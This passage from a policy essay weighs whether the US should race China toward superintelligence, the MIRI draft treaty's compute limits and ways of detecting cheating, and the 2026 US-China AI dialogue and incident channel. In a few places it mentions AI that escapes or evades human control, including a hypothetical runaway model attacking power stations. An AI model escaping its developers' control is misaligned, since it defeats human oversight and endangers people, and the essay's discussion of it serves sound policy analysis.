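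His charge of inconsistency is also fair. He cited IFP's calculation that selling advanced chips to China could cut America's compute advantage to about twofold, a far bigger loss than any of these safety bills would cause. Yet David Sacks opposed safety regulation while supporting chip sales, a combination Wildeford avoids. The claim that safety rules would reduce America's lead only slightly holds up for the rules he and Alexander have in mind, but it doesn't extend to rules that stop development for months.

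### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Even if safety rules impose little burden, the race itself may be dangerous. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. That assumption leads people like Aschenbrenner to favour a race, but the paper argues that it makes racing self-defeating.

If China believed America was about to gain such an advantage, it would have a strong reason to sabotage the project or go to war first. Developers in a hurry would take less care and so be more likely to lose control of what they built. If they kept control, the government or company in charge would hold so much power that democratic checks on it might fail, and the country could lose the freedoms it was racing to protect.

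Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would most like both to hold back and races only because it fears the other will. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that a country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + 2*p*, so it should hold back whenever *p* is above one half. If the 4 and the 3 were swapped, racing alone would be the best result and the country would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where no amount of trust makes holding back worthwhile.

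Each country's incentive to race depends on how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence is. A leader who agrees with Andreessen would expect to gain by racing alone, while one who agrees with Yudkowsky would expect to die first. Wildeford's view that China will stop only if it is losing makes most sense if Beijing still expects to gain from racing. If Beijing has come to fear the technology, reassurance might do more than pressure to persuade it to stop.

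American behaviour could also affect how Beijing sees the race. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that if Chinese leaders think American AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power at home, they may cut corners on safety or even go to war. Wildeford's talk of competition in chips and cloud computing is less provocative than the Action Plan's talk of "dominance", but a large enough American lead would frighten Beijing regardless of how Americans described it.

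The usual reply is that a lead gives a country time to fix problems. Aschenbrenner writes that a "healthy lead" gives democracies a margin of error in the most dangerous period. A country that is six months ahead can stop for five months and still be in front, while a country that is level falls behind if it stops at all.

Pause advocates think this is far too little time. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher, who helped write a draft treaty to halt that development, says racing ahead of China would give only a couple of months to make AI safe. Plan A calls for about ten years. A few months would be enough to repair a known fault or strengthen security, but probably not to work out how to give a superintelligence safe goals, if that is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

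The leader also probably wouldn't spend the time on safety. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it finished training GPT-4 in 2022, and it did spend about six months making the model safer before releasing it. In July 2023, still ahead, it promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence. But it disbanded the team responsible within a year, and Jan Leike, who co-led it, said when he left that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

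Part of the trouble is that individual companies decide whether to slow down, and the country's lead over China doesn't protect them from American rivals. If OpenAI is six months ahead of Moonshot but only a few weeks ahead of Anthropic and Google, it would still risk falling behind those two by slowing down. Alexander notes that Mark Zuckerberg offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion to get ahead of American rivals, about 20 times what the agency that polices chip smuggling spends on chips in a year.

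*The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, an essay hostile to the whole safety movement, argues that its members never explain how going slower would lead to more care. It includes the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Wildeford co-founded, in this criticism. The criticism is fair to people who only call for delay, but less fair to Wildeford. A standard that applied to every American frontier developer would let each of them take the same precautions without losing ground to the others, and a lead over China makes those precautions easier to take. Someone would still have to decide when the danger was great enough to use up that lead.

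## What agreement with China do he and his opponents think possible?

Wildeford expects a lead to help in negotiations, because a country that is losing a race has more reason to call it off. He made this argument in a 2026 reply to alesziegler, which is his clearest recorded statement about what Beijing would accept. There is no record of him proposing terms for an agreement, estimating the probability of one, or commenting on the meetings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in May and September 2026. He has at least thought about the practical side, since the White House memo he assigns to MATS fellows includes the question of what the United States could verify in 30 days.

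### The most ambitious draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has drafted the kind of treaty they call for. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the coalition would press every other country to join.

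The draft would limit the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the draft allows. People could keep using existing models.

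Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. The limit is so low because more chips would reach the banned level sooner. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a developer might get half of that in practice, so 16 of them would manage 8 × 10¹⁵. At that rate they would need about four years to reach the banned level, though only two weeks to reach the level that requires approval.

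Suppose a government decides to cheat with 25,000 H100s, which could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in about three months. The coalition would have several ways to catch it:

1. It would track new chips from the factory to a monitored site. Few companies can make advanced chips, so this is the easiest part, and a shipment that never arrived would be a warning.
2. It would search for chips that already exist, comparing sales records and compulsory declarations with intelligence reports and electricity use. The 25,000 chips would draw more than 30 megawatts, about as much as 25,000 American homes. If a site used that much power without declaring any chips, another country could demand an inspection.
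3. It would watch declared data centres, in case the government did its secret training there. Inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work.
4. It would examine the training runs that the agreement permits. If a developer used an unfamiliar algorithm, inspectors would have evidence that someone had been doing banned research.
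5. It would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough to keep track of.

If the coalition found a violation, it would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and its members could then disrupt the project by other means.

A government would find it hard to hide 25,000 chips from all of this, but better algorithms would reduce the number it needs to hide. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If secret research kept up that pace, a run that takes 25,000 chips today would take about 8,000 next year and about 300 after four years. Three hundred chips fit in one room and use less than half a megawatt. A single discovery could speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's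 language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

For this reason the draft would restrict research as well as chips, although it acknowledges that banning research is "normally a bad idea". The research restrictions would also be the hardest part to verify, since an interview is much weaker evidence than a missing shipment of chips. Monitoring chips would help a little, because researchers need compute to test their ideas.

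Smuggling also makes existing chips harder to find. A Chinese company that bought restricted chips illegally would have to declare hardware it has good reason to deny owning. The servers in the Supermicro case alone could have held tens of thousands of chips. An agreement would probably need an amnesty for such chips, which Washington might be reluctant to grant.

Wildeford's 30 days would not be enough for most of this. In a month the two governments could exchange lists of data centres and check them against satellite images and power records, but finding hidden chips would take much longer. Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready for the full agreement and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. They also accept that the United States would give up its technological lead under it, which is a serious drawback for anyone who shares Wildeford's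 view of China.

### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank, argue that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat. They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with how Germany carried out the Treaty of Versailles. If they are right, an agreement would restrain American AI development while China overtook it.

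The history of arms control partly supports Dodge and Hochberg. The Soviet Union signed a convention against biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly built an enormous programme to make them. But that convention had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let each side inspect the other's bases, and the two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Washington later accused Russia of breaking that treaty too, with a missile it tested after the inspections had ended. Dodge and Hochberg therefore have a strong case against a treaty that relies on promises and a weaker one against a treaty with inspectors, though algorithms are harder to count than missiles.

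Their account of Beijing's motives is more doubtful. A government that planned to gain by cheating ought to be eager for a treaty, but when American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI, in Geneva in 2024, the Chinese were more interested in getting export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects evidence that some Chinese concern is genuine, including warnings from Chinese experts about AI that deceives people or causes human extinction. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023. This evidence doesn't show what Xi would give up, but it makes it harder to assume that all Chinese interest in safety is a trick.

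Accelerationists have said much less about the terms of a deal. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen proposed dealing with China as Ronald Reagan dealt with the Soviet Union, under the slogan "We win, they lose". He has no recorded view on an agreement with inspections. Reagan is an awkward model for opponents of arms control because he signed the missile treaty.

Some people who worked on the chip controls distrust even talks with China. Chris McGuire, who worked on them under President Biden, thinks China sees the American wish for dialogue as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Semafor found that views on talks do not split along party lines, and that even supporters of talks are wary of trusting China.

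### Safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, assumes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that a binding agreement is probably out of reach for now. He calls his alternative "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own AI safer out of self-interest, whatever the other did, and the two would share some of what they learned.

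They could, for example, compare ways to test whether a model can design a new pathogen or evade human control. This is delicate because knowing how to test for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much safer each exchange would make models against how much more capable it would make them. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he argues, the United States should want even its adversaries to have it. He thinks the United States could also learn from China, which has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models.

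Sheehan doesn't expect American officials to take Chinese assurances on trust. He thinks they can tell from a long technical conversation whether the other side has really worked on a problem. An official who can explain in detail how a test works has probably seen one. Such an explanation is useful evidence of competence, but a government can understand a danger and still decide to run the risk.

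In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also call for an exchange of technical practices without negotiation. They would leave out export controls, policy on open models and Chinese access to American models. Sheehan is also firm about export controls, and says the United States should walk away if China only wants relief from them. He argues that a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will not put in the continuing work they need.

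Wildeford's colleague Mark Beall, who is more hawkish, has a similar idea. His Townhall opinion piece from the May summit, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, proposed a "competition floor". Above it, America would tighten export controls and compete as hard as it could, while below it the two governments would coordinate on the use of AI as a weapon and on AI that escapes human control. Beall asked the presidents to acknowledge the shared risk in one sentence and to each give an official the authority to work out the rest. Wildeford has not publicly endorsed this, though it is compatible with everything he has said about chips. He has no recorded position on whether Washington should ever trade chips for safety commitments.

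Parallel measures work best where each country gains by acting alone. Neither government wants terrorists to get hold of a powerful model, for example, and each has reason to prevent it without a treaty. Parallel measures work less well where safety means slowing down, because each country must worry that the other will carry on. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, contact might help by making each side more confident that the other will hold back. But a diplomat can easily say that his country would rather not race, and most governments would want inspectors before making a decision as large as slowing down. Sheehan concedes that his approach may be insufficient.

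### What the two governments have done

At the Geneva meeting in May 2024, American officials complained about China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*). According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the meeting produced no joint statement or specific project. The Carnegie Endowment partly blames the makeup of the delegations, because Washington sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while Beijing sent foreign policy specialists.

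Later that year Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* calls this a signed agreement, but Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* describes it as a joint statement, which is more accurate. The statement was brief and had no means of verification. It also required little of either country, since neither had said it wanted to let a machine make that decision.

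Official talks on AI then lapsed until 2026. That April, Kelly and colleagues, including Beall, returned from China convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue. When Trump met Xi in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors", as Lawder (2026) puts it in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

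The presidents signed no AI agreement in Beijing, though some accounts made this sound like a finished deal. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed* points out that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned their competition over technology. The two sides had agreed only to start talking again, which China's foreign ministry confirmed after the visit without giving an agenda.

Palmer (2026), in *Why Trump and Xi Won't Cooperate on AI Safety*, thought the prospects for cooperation poor before the next summit, in Washington in September, because the two leaders had such different ideas about AI and how to regulate it. Even so, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, and the Chinese government published almost the same text a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The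 American text uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI", but this is only Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Palmer was right that the summit would produce nothing binding. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that it ended without a formal AI agreement. The texts put no limit on what either country may build.

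An incident channel could still matter a good deal. Suppose an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese power stations. Beijing might take this for an act of war, and a quick warning from Washington could prevent retaliation. But the warning would work only if Beijing believed it, and Beijing might not, since a country that had attacked on purpose might also blame a runaway model. Regular technical contact would make it easier to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, which is a good reason to have the dialogue as well as the channel.

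Bessent added in New York on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The talks were due that month, but it isn't clear whether they took place on time.

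The arrangement's usefulness will depend on these details. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, support from the two leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process". Wildeford's proposed accident investigator could help, since someone in Washington would have to establish what had happened before telling Beijing.

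### Does a lead help diplomacy?

Bessent said in May that China was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. Beall similarly wrote that the Geneva talks failed because Washington lacked leverage, and that it now had that leverage. Every Chinese counterpart Beall met in April brought up American policies such as the export controls, then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition.

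The dates don't fit this explanation very well. The United States was already ahead in 2024 and had restricted chip sales to China since 2022, yet the Geneva talks achieved nothing. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July 2026, and in September China agreed to more than it had in May.

Fear of the technology explains the timing better. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos in April showed both governments that a model could find serious flaws in the software they depend on. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argued before the September summit that recent incidents of rogue AI had made talks on loss of control more urgent and that such talks might be possible. The American lead may have contributed, because the model that alarmed Beijing was American and Chinese companies had nothing to match it, but that doesn't show that pressure on chips brought China into talks.

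Critics of the controls argue the opposite, that restrictions feed the distrust that prevents agreement. The Geneva meeting supports this argument, since Chinese officials spent it complaining about restrictions. The events of 2026 support it less. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the two sides revived their dialogue with the chip dispute unresolved, and that Beijing felt less urgency about the controls as it built up its own industry. But Washington had loosened the controls that January by considering H200 sales case by case, so 2026 is not a clean test of whether talks can succeed under maximum pressure.

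Neither Wildeford nor his opponents can prove much from agreements that require countries to give up so little. A country might accept a hotline whether it was winning, losing or merely nervous. Wildeford's claim is about a halt, which would require both countries to give up a great deal, and no American president has yet offered China one.

His reasoning is sound, though limited. Suppose America is six months ahead and China expects the gap to grow to a year. China would then be better off if both countries stopped now than if they kept racing. But if China expected to close the gap, stopping would keep it behind when it could have caught up. So China's incentive to stop depends more on where it thinks the race is heading than on how far behind it is today.

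By the same calculation, America becomes less willing to stop as its prospects improve. A president who expects to be a year ahead gives up more by freezing the gap at six months, and would do it only out of fear of what comes next. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), while Xi said in Washington that it must develop under human control. Xi gave up nothing by saying so and may not hold to it in a real negotiation. Even so, if America's lead grew large enough to persuade Beijing to stop, Wildeford could find the White House harder to persuade.
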